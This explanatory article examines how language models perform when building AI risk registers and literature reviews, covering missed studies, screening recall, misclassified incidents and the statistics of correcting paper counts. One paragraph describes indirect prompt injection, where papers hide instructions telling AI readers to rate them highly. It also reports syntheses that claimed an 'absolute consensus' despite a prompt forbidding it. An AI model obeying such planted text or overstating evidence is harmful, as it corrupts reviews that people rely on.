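GPT-OSS-120B almost never missed a real risk, but it also accepted between a quarter and nearly half of the risks that didn't apply. If someone asks a model like this about every category in a taxonomy, it will fill a register with false entries. The negative wording cut LITMUS's false entries by two-thirds and made it miss nearly six times as many real risks, so LITMUS seems sensitive to the wording, although Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it isn't. The "no-risk" answers are also only as good as ChatGPT's judgement.

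A more basic drawback of searching for evidence is that it can't distinguish a speculative threat from a hallucinated one. When LITMUS finds too little evidence to decide, it gives the same verdict as when the evidence contradicts the claim. Risks from several AI systems interacting often fail the check even where they apply, because there is less literature about them. Tirupathi and colleagues recommend using the tool alongside experts who try to anticipate new hazards.

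LITMUS also rejected a risk that had already caused harm. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying division after its software mispredicted house prices. Given an anonymous description of such a system, LITMUS found papers about highly accurate price prediction and rejected poor performance as a risk. The papers may all have been right about their own models, but they weren't evidence about the system described.

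### What false entries cost

Someone has to read each false entry before rejecting it. With GPT-4o's selection, Microsoft's analysts would have had to look at 175 irrelevant articles to get 98 relevant ones. That is still less work than looking at all 488, so low precision can be acceptable when rejection is quick. Rejecting a threat takes longer, because the reviewer may have to trace the source, think through the mechanism and ask an engineer whether the component exists. Analysing a single incident typically takes several hours, according to a survey of analysts by Chen and colleagues at Microsoft.

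If the review misses a false entry, a team may spend money on the wrong safeguard or neglect one it needs. ThreatForest bases its suggested safeguards partly on the ATT&CK technique it has matched to each attack step, and the panel judged only 29% of 1,683 matches defensible. The safeguards scored better, at 0.68, perhaps because the model was also given details of the application. But a security team that set its priorities by counting techniques would be relying on mostly wrong labels.

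Near-duplicates are a different problem because each one can pass all three tests. ThreatForest analyses its threats separately, so it models a single compromised account twice if an attacker could use it both to steal data and to gain further privileges. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which sorts attacks on language models from 932 papers into 507 types, notes that inconsistent names make papers hard to compare. A model that gathers threats from those papers could also easily list one attack under several names. STRIDE had a similar problem before language models existed, and *TRACE* lists "threat explosion" among STRIDE's known weaknesses.

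A long threat register may cover only a few distinct mechanisms, so counting mechanisms is more informative than counting entries. Two entries should probably be merged if their threats have the same cause, pass through the same component and need the same safeguard.

Asking a single model for more risks may not add much variety, because the model tends to return plausible but generic ones such as privacy and bias. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, had models play different people affected by a companion chatbot and pass ideas to one another. The resulting risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than a single model's list, and were no less plausible. The study covered only one chatbot, but it suggests that a team can ask for more unusual threats without simply getting more false ones.

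## Relevant research that the model misses

Besides false entries, a review can have omissions. A relevant study can drop out at six points:

- Query: the search words don't match the words the study uses.
- Database: the collection doesn't include the study, or it indexes only titles and abstracts.
- Access: the full text is behind a paywall, or the website blocks automated visitors.
- Ranking: the study comes so far down the results that nobody reaches it.
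- Screening: a person or model wrongly judges the study irrelevant.
- Synthesis: the study is in the collection, but the finished review leaves it out.

A review can miss relevant studies at each stage, and these losses multiply. If the search finds 80% of the relevant studies, screening keeps 80% of those and the write-up uses 80% of what remains, about half reach the reader.

### The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025

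The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* is an annual survey of the field. The 2025 edition covers research from the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts it into about 70 agendas, each a loose group of papers and organisations with similar aims or methods. The project's *Methodology* page describes how the review was made.

The search covered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. "Steerability" was included because some academics use it for what others call alignment. The search also covered all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, all posts on the Alignment Forum, and posts about AI on LessWrong, a related discussion site. Other sources were link lists compiled by other people, conference pages and a year of Twitter.

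The reviewers collected about 300 links by hand, then wrote software that brought the total to over 3,000. A language model filtered the links for relevance and assigned them to agendas. The reviewers gave it one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but the filtering still had "systematic omissions", so they went through the filtered links by hand, reclassified them and added many more. The finished review has 700 or 800 links (it gives both figures).

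The paper doesn't report how many relevant links the model rejected or what those links had in common. The manual pass covered only links that had survived the filter, so although the filter was set to be lenient, a relevant paper it rejected could return only if someone found it another way.

The model did no better at organising the field. The authors had drafted a taxonomy from the previous year's list, their own expertise and the first papers they collected. They asked the model to revise it from the bottom up to fit the new papers, but "the results weren't very good", and automatic clustering didn't work well either. They kept their own taxonomy, and split and merged agendas as they worked through them.

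Some of their checks went beyond the links they had gathered. They had ten friends in AI safety read the draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to look over the parts in their speciality. For most agendas with no public output that year, they asked the people involved whether anything was missing.

Even after all this, the review says of early-stage work that "in general we fail and mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. A risk catalogue compiled this way could miss new dangers, which may well start as worries that nobody yet knows how to study. The review also used only public information, so neither the model nor the researchers could find ideas that existed only in private documents. It warns readers not to treat a paper's absence as strong evidence that the paper is irrelevant. It deliberately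 leaves out misuse, policy and several other areas, so it is a poor guide to AI risk as a whole.

### A search for 102 known articles

Nobody has a complete list of AI safety research to compare with the Shallow Review. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had such a list for a much smaller subject, the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. A 2025 review led by Schultz had found 102 articles containing that exact phrase. The team tested AI tools on finding the articles, interpreting each one, synthesising them and proposing future research.

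Five tools did the first step in July and August 2026. The team then repeated the search with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, after logging in to a university library.

| Tool | Articles found in the first search (of 102) | Found with library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42 (41%) | 82 (80%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 40 (39%) | not tested |
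| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 16 (16%) | not tested |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 15 (15%) | 79 (77%) |
| Claude's web interface (Claude Opus 5) | 7 (7%) | not tested |

In the first search, the five tools together found 57 articles. Gemini's recall may be higher than it looks, because its output gave a total of 35 articles but listed only 16.

Access explains most of the difference between the two columns. With the same model and prompt, Claude Code found five times as many articles after login. Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform, where it went from 12 of 62 articles to 53. Both paywalls and website blocks kept the agents from articles. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, and the tools together found 10 of its 11, but Claude Code found none before login because the society's website blocked it. Logging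 in got the agents past some of these blocks as well as the paywalls, so the test can't separate the two effects.

Even with a login, a tool can't search the text of some articles. Wiley provides articles published in the journal *Weather* before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a search for a phrase inside them finds nothing. The tools found 2 of 11 *Weather* articles from that period, compared with 7 of 11 from other journals. The database also matters. Web of Science, which indexes only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

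The tools missed older research more often. They found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. With the library login, Codex found old and new articles at about the same rate, but Claude Code still found only 39% of those published before 2000, compared with 93% of those from 2020 onwards.

Most of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing, and omitting those might not matter much to a reviewer. But 18 discuss it substantially, and individual tools found between 4 and 12 of them. Only four are specifically about the plume. All five tools missed the same one of those four, a 1998 study in *Weather*, unless it was among the articles that Gemini didn't name.

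For the second step, the researchers gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents a user uploads. All three identified the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial.

In the third step, each tool had all the articles and wrote a synthesis, but some articles went missing again. Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, NotebookLM cited 16 and Codex cited 13. Four of the five that Codex left out dated from 2020 or later, so its synthesis favoured older work, whereas the searches had favoured newer work. Two experts scored the syntheses blind and found them largely accurate but short on insight. All three tools also overstated the agreement in the literature, and one claimed an "absolute consensus" although the prompt had forbidden claims of consensus without evidence.

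In the fourth step, Codex and Claude Code proposed research close to the human review's recommendations, while NotebookLM repeated gaps already identified in the articles. All three also strayed into broader subjects.

Al Kalbani and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- search with subscription access, and read the tool's search record to see where a site blocked it;
- search publishers' websites and databases directly, in case whole journals are missing;
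- run a separate search for older work;
- have a person judge how important each article is;
- write a detailed prompt, including the rules for what to include;
- check the claims and quotations in a synthesis against the sources;
- ignore how confident the tool sounds;
- have an expert review the output.

The test covered one topic, with one run per tool in each condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Paywalls probably matter less in AI safety, because much of the work is on arXiv and public forums. But a review of AI risks may also need research from law, social science and safety engineering, much of which isn't free.

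An exact phrase is also easier to search for than a broad subject. *TaxoBench* (2026) measured how many of the papers cited in expert surveys AI research agents could find. The best of seven agents found 21%. Three current agents found at most 25% in a re-test, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers. Some of the shortfall may reflect differences in judgment, since two experts writing on the same subject wouldn't cite all the same papers.

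### How a failed search can look like a gap

If a review finds nothing on a subject, readers may conclude that nobody has studied it. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) shows how a technical fault can cause this mistake. PARIS is an open-source system in which a team of Claude agents carries out a review from the first search to the finished draft. The researchers ran it on two topics in October 2026 and then examined the files it left.

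One run reviewed AI methods for systematic reviews. The search agent fetched results with a web tool that cut long pages short, so for most queries to OpenAlex, a large open index of research, it captured only the first five or six records. The agent also discarded records it considered off-topic without logging them. None of the 123 papers in the final collection dealt with removing duplicate records or registering review protocols.

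Tools for removing duplicates already exist, and Cruz and colleagues attribute their absence from the search results to the queries. A reader could easily mistake that absence for a gap in the literature, and a funder might pay someone to fill it. The same run also lost information later, when the agent stored one-sentence paraphrases with a median length of 68 characters instead of abstracts, and the screening relied on those. The finished draft cited only 28 of the 123 papers.

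The other run was about how chatbots affect university students. Its settings mentioned "about 200 papers", so the agent took only the first page of results for each query, although OpenAlex reported between 18,000 and 95,000 matches. Only one of the 79 papers accepted in the first round dated from before 2023, which made it look as if hardly anyone had studied educational chatbots before ChatGPT.

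This time the system flagged the problem in its own quality report, and the researcher asked for a second search aimed at earlier years and older kinds of chatbot. That search and the reference lists of papers already found raised the number of pre-2023 studies to 19.

Anyone could have found both faults in the logs by comparing the number of matches the database reported with the number of records the agent saved. Before reporting a gap, a team should make that comparison and also search for the missing subject by name.

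Models sometimes find more of the relevant research than people do. Cruz and colleagues cite an earlier test on 100 published medical reviews in which a system called TrialMind found 71% to 83% of the relevant studies, while search strategies written by people found 14% to 23%.

### Relevant papers lost in screening

A model can reject relevant papers even when the search has found them all. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) gave 15 models titles and abstracts from 24 published reviews and compared the models' decisions with those of the original reviewers. On a sample of 1,726 papers, the seven older models rejected 49% of the relevant ones on average, and the eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rejected 59%.

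The newer models excluded more papers. GPT-4o, one of the older models, missed 36% of the relevant papers, and only about half of the papers it kept were relevant. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 62%, but three-quarters of the papers it kept were relevant. On a combined score that counts both kinds of error, the newer models did slightly better when every review had equal weight and slightly worse when every paper did. So performance in this test had more or less stalled, and it had got worse for reviewers who mainly want to avoid omissions. But the team ran most of the newer models at a low reasoning setting, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

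Results were much better in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026). People and models screened the same 1,131 records for a review of the social meaning of gaze. GPT-5.4, the lead researcher and a team of four trained assistants each found 82% to 83% of the eligible papers. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57% of all the records, while GPT-5.4 and the people kept 42% to 45%.

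All of these recall figures are probably too high. A paper could count as eligible only if someone had read it in full, and nobody read the 209 records that didn't advance or the 63 papers that the team couldn't obtain.

Two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same instructions and files had almost the same recall but disagreed about 94 records, 29 of which were eligible. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised recall to about 87%. Compared with an average single run, the reviewers would have had to read 47 more papers in full, 14 or 15 of which were eligible. That seems worth the extra reading for a review where omissions matter.

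Other tests found results between these or higher. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B kept 72% of the relevant papers across seven diseases, with recall from 64% for Marburg virus to 77% for Zika. Cruz and colleagues cite a reported recall of 97% for the otto-SR system in medical screening, compared with 82% for human reviewers.

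### Why screening recall varies so much

The share of relevant papers that a model misses seems to depend more on the review's topic than on the model. Huotala and colleagues found that, on their full set of 34,528 papers, models missed 18% of the relevant papers in one review and 85% in another. Some reviews have criteria that nobody can check from a title and abstract, such as the year of publication. Others have criteria that use words with vague or disputed meanings.

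Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined why models and researchers disagreed in six software engineering reviews. Recurring causes included unclear boundaries around key terms, too much weight on particular keywords and wrong guesses about a paper's topic. Many AI safety terms could cause the same problems. "Alignment" has other meanings elsewhere in science, and the Shallow Review's search for it brought in unrelated papers on indexing sequences. A model that looks for "alignment" could also reject a relevant paper that uses only "steerability".

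Clearer criteria help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria of seven difficult reviews by spelling out abbreviations, splitting compound rules and replacing negative wording, but recall improved only slightly.

Changes to the prompt have sometimes had larger effects. Huotala and colleagues describe one earlier study in which changing a rating scale from 1–5 to 1–10 significantly affected the results, and another in which optimising the prompt improved recall by between 3.7% and 37.1%, depending on the model. The second study used 100 papers on which models had disagreed most, so ordinary papers would probably show smaller gains. Figalová and colleagues kept every record that a model marked "unclear", which may partly explain their higher recall. They also found that models recovered fewer eligible papers when given all the records at once than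 in separate files.

A team can also train a model for a specific review. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports that this greatly improved a very small model, which then wrongly rejected few papers. But the training only suits that review, and the paper recommends using such models as second screeners at least, so a person would still do the first screening.

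With this much variation, a recall figure from someone else's review is a poor guide to recall in a new one. A safety team that wants to know its model's recall has to test the model on papers from the team's own subject, with the prompt the team intends to use.

Papers can also contain text meant to sway AI readers, such as an instruction to rate the paper highly, perhaps hidden from human readers. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and any agent that reads web documents is exposed to it. It could get a weak paper into a review or push a better one down the ranking. A screening system should treat everything in a paper as material to assess, never as instructions, and a person should check any paper that appears to address the model.

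### Which work goes missing

The losses in the 102-article test were concentrated in old articles and certain journals, and losses like these can slant a review as well as make it thinner. Models can also miss well-known work. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby, 2026) describes an older test in which the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate reviews of AI in education from two open databases. One review, on ethics and algorithmic bias, cited nothing by Wayne Holmes or Ryan Baker, whose work the researchers consider essential. They suspect that the choice of databases partly caused the omission.

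A model's selection can also change what a review concludes. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) started with 280 papers on how food systems change. A language model picked the papers for one review and researchers picked those for another, and the two selections overlapped by only about 20%. The same model then wrote both reviews from the same prompt.

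The review based on the model's selection was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral. The researchers' selection included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, and the review based on it was critical and addressed power. Nobody had asked for either slant. Lahlou and colleagues think that models favour mainstream work because they are statistical, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

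One qualitative comparison proves very little. It covers one topic, and the researchers judged the reviews themselves. No second group of experts chose from the same pool, so we don't know whether two human selections would have overlapped by much more than 20%. A low overlap also doesn't show which selection was better. The researchers may have preferred critical work, and a model's selection isn't wrong because it doesn't reflect that preference.

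The comparison shows that the choice of papers can unintentionally change a review's whole outlook. The same could happen to a catalogue of AI risks if, for instance, a model picked mostly papers from large AI companies and passed over critics who publish elsewhere. A team can check for this by having a researcher and a model choose papers separately from the same pool, then reading the papers that only one of them chose.

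## Risks and papers put in the wrong category

A model can find a paper, correctly judge it relevant and still put it in the wrong category. That category then includes a paper it shouldn't, and the right category is missing one. The error is easy to overlook because the paper is real and the total number of papers stays the same.

These mistakes matter because people use the number of papers in each category to judge how neglected a risk is. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) helped MIT sort AI laws and policies by risk, partly to show which risks governance neglects. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* infers from such counts that legislators are willing to give attention and resources to model safety rather than to "human centered risks", among which it oddly includes AI welfare. It adds that a low count may only mean that few people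 discuss the risk yet.

Readers can draw similar conclusions from incident counts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, shows automatically generated labels based on MIT's seven domains. There are 283 incidents under malicious use, 261 under failures of AI systems, and 219 under discrimination and toxicity. The five largest domains contain 948 of the 988 classified incidents, leaving about 40 for harms from how people interact with AI and for socioeconomic and environmental harms.

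Those harms may be rare, or they may seldom make the news, but the labels could also be wrong. Suppose someone in a medical emergency trusts a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Under MIT's definitions, this could count as overreliance, exposure to harmful content, false information or a lack of capability. Those categories belong to four domains, so the choice of label affects how large each domain looks. It would also affect any later comparison between a risk catalogue and real incidents.

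### MIT's test on ten incidents

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from this database, and its results have appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and an extra one from each of the three most common. The reviewers used the same instructions as the models and had to ignore anything they already knew about the incidents. Each incident needed five kinds of label:

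- severity, rated separately for ten types of harm;
- risk level under the European Union's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable;
- cause, under MIT's Causal Taxonomy;
- one of the seven domains;
- one of the 24 subdomains.

The reviewers first worked separately, and their agreement at this stage became the human baseline. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus, which the team used to score the models.

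For severity and risk level, the team measured agreement with a score that penalises large differences more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. The two experts scored 0.56 with each other on risk level but only 0.31 on severity, so a model could match them on severity with a fairly low score.

With the original instructions, every model beat the human baseline on cause, and several matched or beat it on severity and domain. The models that fell short on subdomain missed the baseline by about one incident. Scores were much worse on risk level, where Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 all scored below zero. Across all the tests, 57% of the errors put the risk too low and 43% put it too high, so caution alone doesn't explain them. The team thinks the models had trouble telling the levels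 apart.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions, and it proposed five clarifications. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every kind of label. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer in repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a model can misread a category the same way every time.

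The team concludes that models are about as accurate as the human baseline and that automatic classification is viable. This study is weak evidence for that, though automatic classification may well be viable. The researchers used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to report the improved result, so they plan to set some incidents aside for a later test. Ten incidents are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model gets seven of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

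The human baseline is also easier to beat than it seems, because it measures how often the reviewers agree with each other, while the models' scores measure how often they agree with the consensus. Suppose two reviewers agree on six incidents out of ten and settle each of the other four by adopting one reviewer's answer. The reviewers then match the consensus on eight incidents on average. A model that matches it on seven beats the baseline of six but does worse than the average reviewer.

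For incidents that fit several categories, such as the chatbot emergency, MIT suggests that future models could score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one. The scores would at least show when two or more categories fit almost equally well.

### The "governance failure" count

The same MIT group had a more serious problem with laws and policies. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted a way to sort more than 950 documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The documents came from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. According to CSET, the group compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the rest. The most widely covered risk was "governance failure".

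MIT defines this category as inadequate regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. Lawmakers are unlikely to write about that more than about privacy or security. More likely, the model put documents in this category because they contained words like "oversight", which are common in governance documents.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's list of the most covered risks, governance failure came second, behind security vulnerabilities, but was marked with an asterisk. The researchers explained in a note that the model's understanding of the category "is not correct enough so we cannot use the conclusion". The warning is clear, but anyone who copied only the list would have missed it.

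In April 2026 the team published a new version with more than 1,000 documents, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). According to an article of the same title in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, the team replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage) and revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident. But the model still tended to treat broad terms such as "risk management" as coverage of governance failure.

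The new version doesn't seem to have fixed the problem, and in one respect it has made the problem harder to spot. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's later page still lists governance failure second, but it replaces the asterisk and specific warning with a general caution that the model overestimates coverage where governance-related language is present. According to the initiative's overview of the project, systematic validation is still under way, and the team relies on spot-checks in the meantime.

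The high rank of governance failure isn't evidence that it gets plenty of attention, whether or not one accepts the model's reading. A law that creates an AI regulator does, in a sense, address inadequate regulation, but so does almost every other document in an archive of AI governance, and a category that includes nearly all of them can't show what lawmakers care about.

The six-document pilot was unlikely to show whether the model was misapplying a category, since six documents provide at most six tests of any one category. A team could do better by reading a few dozen documents from each of the largest and smallest categories and comparing them with the written definitions. Average accuracy across all 24 subdomains could be high even if the model consistently misapplied one of them.

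### Correcting a count of AI safety papers

If researchers know how often a model makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its counts with simple arithmetic. The AI Safety Research Tracker is a good example. It used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2019 and 2026. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety and sorted these into 17 subdomains. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, has 657 papers. Control, which aims to prevent a model from doing damage even if it tries to, has nine, and AI welfare has two.

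The correction needs two rates: the model's recall, here called sensitivity, and its specificity, which is the share of non-safety papers that it correctly leaves out. The papers labelled as safety are the real ones that the model catches plus the others that it wrongly includes:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

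The tracker's makers published the classifier's reasoning for each paper, but their results don't come with these two rates, so the ones used here are hypothetical. Suppose that sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%. Then

true share = (0.0417 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0317 / 0.89 = 3.56%

or about 1,990 papers. The model would have caught about 1,790 of these and missed 199, and it would have wrongly included 538 others. Nearly a quarter of the papers labelled as safety would be something else, even though the model was right about 99% of the non-safety papers.

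Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Hypothetical sensitivity | Hypothetical specificity | Corrected number of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 2,289 |
| 90% | 99% | 1,989 |
| 90% | 98% | 1,377 |
| 80% | 99% | 2,241 |

Losing one percentage point of specificity changes the result far more than losing ten points of sensitivity, because there are more than 50,000 non-safety papers and even a tiny error rate among them produces hundreds of false entries.

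The tracker's early years provide a rough check on these assumptions. In 2019 the model labelled nine of 2,701 papers as safety. With a specificity of 99%, it would have wrongly labelled about 27 papers as safety if none of them were, so the formula gives a negative number for that year, as it does for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Specificity was therefore almost certainly above 99% in those years.

Specificity may have dropped since then, because far more papers are now about language models, and it can be hard to tell a safety paper from an ordinary paper about making a model behave better. If so, some of the reported growth in safety's share, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, could come from classification errors. But even a specificity of 98% in 2026 would leave about 860 safety papers that year, or 7.2%, so the growth looks real.

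The counts for small subdomains are much less reliable. Correcting the count for control would require error rates for control specifically. If the model wrongly gave that label to five of the more than 2,300 other safety papers, most of the nine papers listed under control would be false entries. The model could also have missed papers that belong there. For example, a paper about watching an untrusted model for sabotage might belong under control, but the model could have put it under monitoring or scalable oversight, which have 53 and 164 papers.

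### A second count, with a different definition

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted safety papers in a similar way, but screened them in two stages. The first model sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. When it was unsure, it had to keep the paper as safety or ethics for the second stage to decide. The first stage kept 3,172 papers as safety. A second model then read each of these with longer instructions and confirmed 2,182. Stopping after the first stage would have made the count of safety papers 45% higher.

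The two counts can be compared by subdomain. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack.

| Subdomain | AI Safety Research Tracker (2,328 papers) | Silva (2,182 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
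| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

Some differences are expected because Silva included conferences on language processing and ethics but left out 2026, the year with the most safety papers in the tracker. But the counts of dangerous-capability evaluations differ by a factor of five, so no single one of the smaller figures deserves much weight. Control and AI welfare are rare at these conferences in both counts, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both projects used DeepSeek models.

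Neither count is enough to show that these subjects are rare in AI safety as a whole. The tracker covers only papers accepted for the main conferences, and its makers point out that much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. Even a perfect classifier would miss that work, and the correction formula doesn't account for it, because it only estimates how many of the 55,794 papers are about safety. Finding out whether control research is neglected would require collecting and classifying the work published elsewhere too.

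The definition of safety can affect the results more than the classifier's mistakes do. Silva used a narrow definition, centred on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Only 27% of the papers that an earlier study by Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety met this definition. Most of the rest went under reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller had counted subjects such as robustness and uncertainty as safety.

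Neither definition is wrong. Deciding where to draw such boundaries takes judgement, which may be why the Shallow Review kept its own taxonomy after trying a model's. But a team has to settle on a definition before it can meaningfully measure sensitivity and specificity, and readers should compare the definitions behind two counts before comparing the counts.

### Agreement on rare categories

Researchers often test a classifier by checking how often two coders, human or model, agree. The result can be very misleading for rare categories. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 incidents and each flags 20 as involving loss of control, with 10 flagged by both. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 98%. But they agree on only a third of the 30 incidents that at least one of them flagged.

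Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each person flagged 2% of the incidents at random, both would flag the same incident 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02), and neither would flag it 96.04% of the time (0.98 × 0.98). Chance agreement is therefore 96.08%, and

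kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

By convention, researchers call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement and values above 0.80 almost perfect agreement. The score MIT used for severity is a version of kappa for ordered ratings, so 1 still means perfect agreement and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

If a model that never flags anything replaces the second person, it disagrees with the first person only on the 20 incidents that person flagged. Agreement is still 98%, but kappa is 0. A team that looked only at raw agreement couldn't tell this useless model from a careful human coder.

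Critics of kappa object that it can be very low even when two coders rarely disagree. Silva tested the second stage by having a model from another family, Google's Gemma 4, repeat it on a sample. The two models agreed on whether to confirm a paper in 85% of cases, but kappa was only 0.46. Since most papers passed this stage, the models would often have agreed by chance. Silva also reports a value of 0.79 for Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. A study author reviewed 34 of the disagreements and chose the same label as the study's own model in 29.

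AC1 may be fairer when a category is common, but it doesn't help much with rare risks. In the example of 1,000 incidents, it gives 0.98 both for the two people who share half their flags and for the model that never flags anything. It is safest to publish the four counts behind any such score: the number of items flagged by both coders, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

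### When human coders disagree too

Experts also disagree about categories, so it seems unfair to expect a model to match a single correct answer. A study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), supports this view. GPT-5-mini read news articles about incidents and listed the actions that people took afterwards, such as withdrawing a product or suing its maker. It then labelled 6,893 of these lists, giving each up to five of 32 subcategories.

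Two people labelled 300 of the lists without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The overlap in the table below is the number of labels that two coders both used, divided by the number that at least one of them used.

| Coders compared | Overlap in labels | Kappa | Identical sets of labels (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.66 | 0.76 | 81 |
| Model and first person | 0.76 | 0.84 | 145 |
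| Model and second person | 0.81 | 0.88 | 165 |

The model's classifications matched each person's more closely than the people's matched each other's. This could be expected if each person had some quirks and the model's classifications were more typical. For a count over thousands of incidents, this favours using the model, and it would be hard to argue that a single human coder would have done better.

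But agreement was weaker in some categories than overall. For protections against conflicts of interest, the two people agreed on 97% of the lists, yet kappa was only 0.17. They both applied the label to the same list only once, while one of them used it alone twice and the other used it alone seven times. On denial, where a company rejects responsibility or refuses to act, the model agreed with the first person less (0.48) than the two people agreed with each other (0.60). For readers who want to know how often companies deny responsibility, the figures for that subcategory are more useful than the average.

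The people also labelled the model's summaries of the articles, so they couldn't have noticed errors in them. Popchanovska and colleagues checked the summaries separately on 100 articles, using another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which judged 87% of the extracted statements faithful to the source. In one article about a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer, the summarising model recorded that a company had restricted its product. The restriction was real, but Apple had imposed it on its own tool for summarising news.

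A more basic limitation is that the model and the two people saw only the names of the subcategories, not their definitions. Their agreement shows that they understood the names in similar ways, but not that they applied the categories as the researchers had defined them. For example, a model could easily misread "Governance failure", and two people who had only the name might do the same.

Mistakes can distort a count less when several people divide the coding. One may use a label too freely and another too rarely, so some of their errors cancel out. A single model can apply the same misreading to every document, and adding more documents won't correct it. A lone human coder has the same weakness, and one person coded each risk in MIT's repository.

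Popchanovska and colleagues had already written rules for the hardest boundaries between categories. For instance, if a company shuts down a chatbot and later restores it, the shutdown counts as a restriction and the restoration as recovery. Adding these rules to the prompt and giving them to the human coders would test whether the model can apply the taxonomy as intended.

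## Blind spots that models share

A team that worries about gaps in a model's list of threats might ask a second model what the first one missed. If the second model has nothing to add, the list looks complete. The argument for doubting this goes as follows:

- A model that has to name threats proposes the ones that its training made prominent.
- Other models learned from much of the same text, and their developers then refined them in similar ways.
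- Different models therefore tend to leave out the same threats.
- So when two models agree that a list is complete, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent checkers.

The argument doesn't make a second model useless. How much the second check is worth depends on how often the two models' omissions coincide.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose that two models each miss 10% of the threats to a system. If their omissions are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the models tend to miss the same threats, the share is larger:

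share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share that each model misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models miss exactly the same threats. With a correlation of 0.5,

share that both miss = 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%

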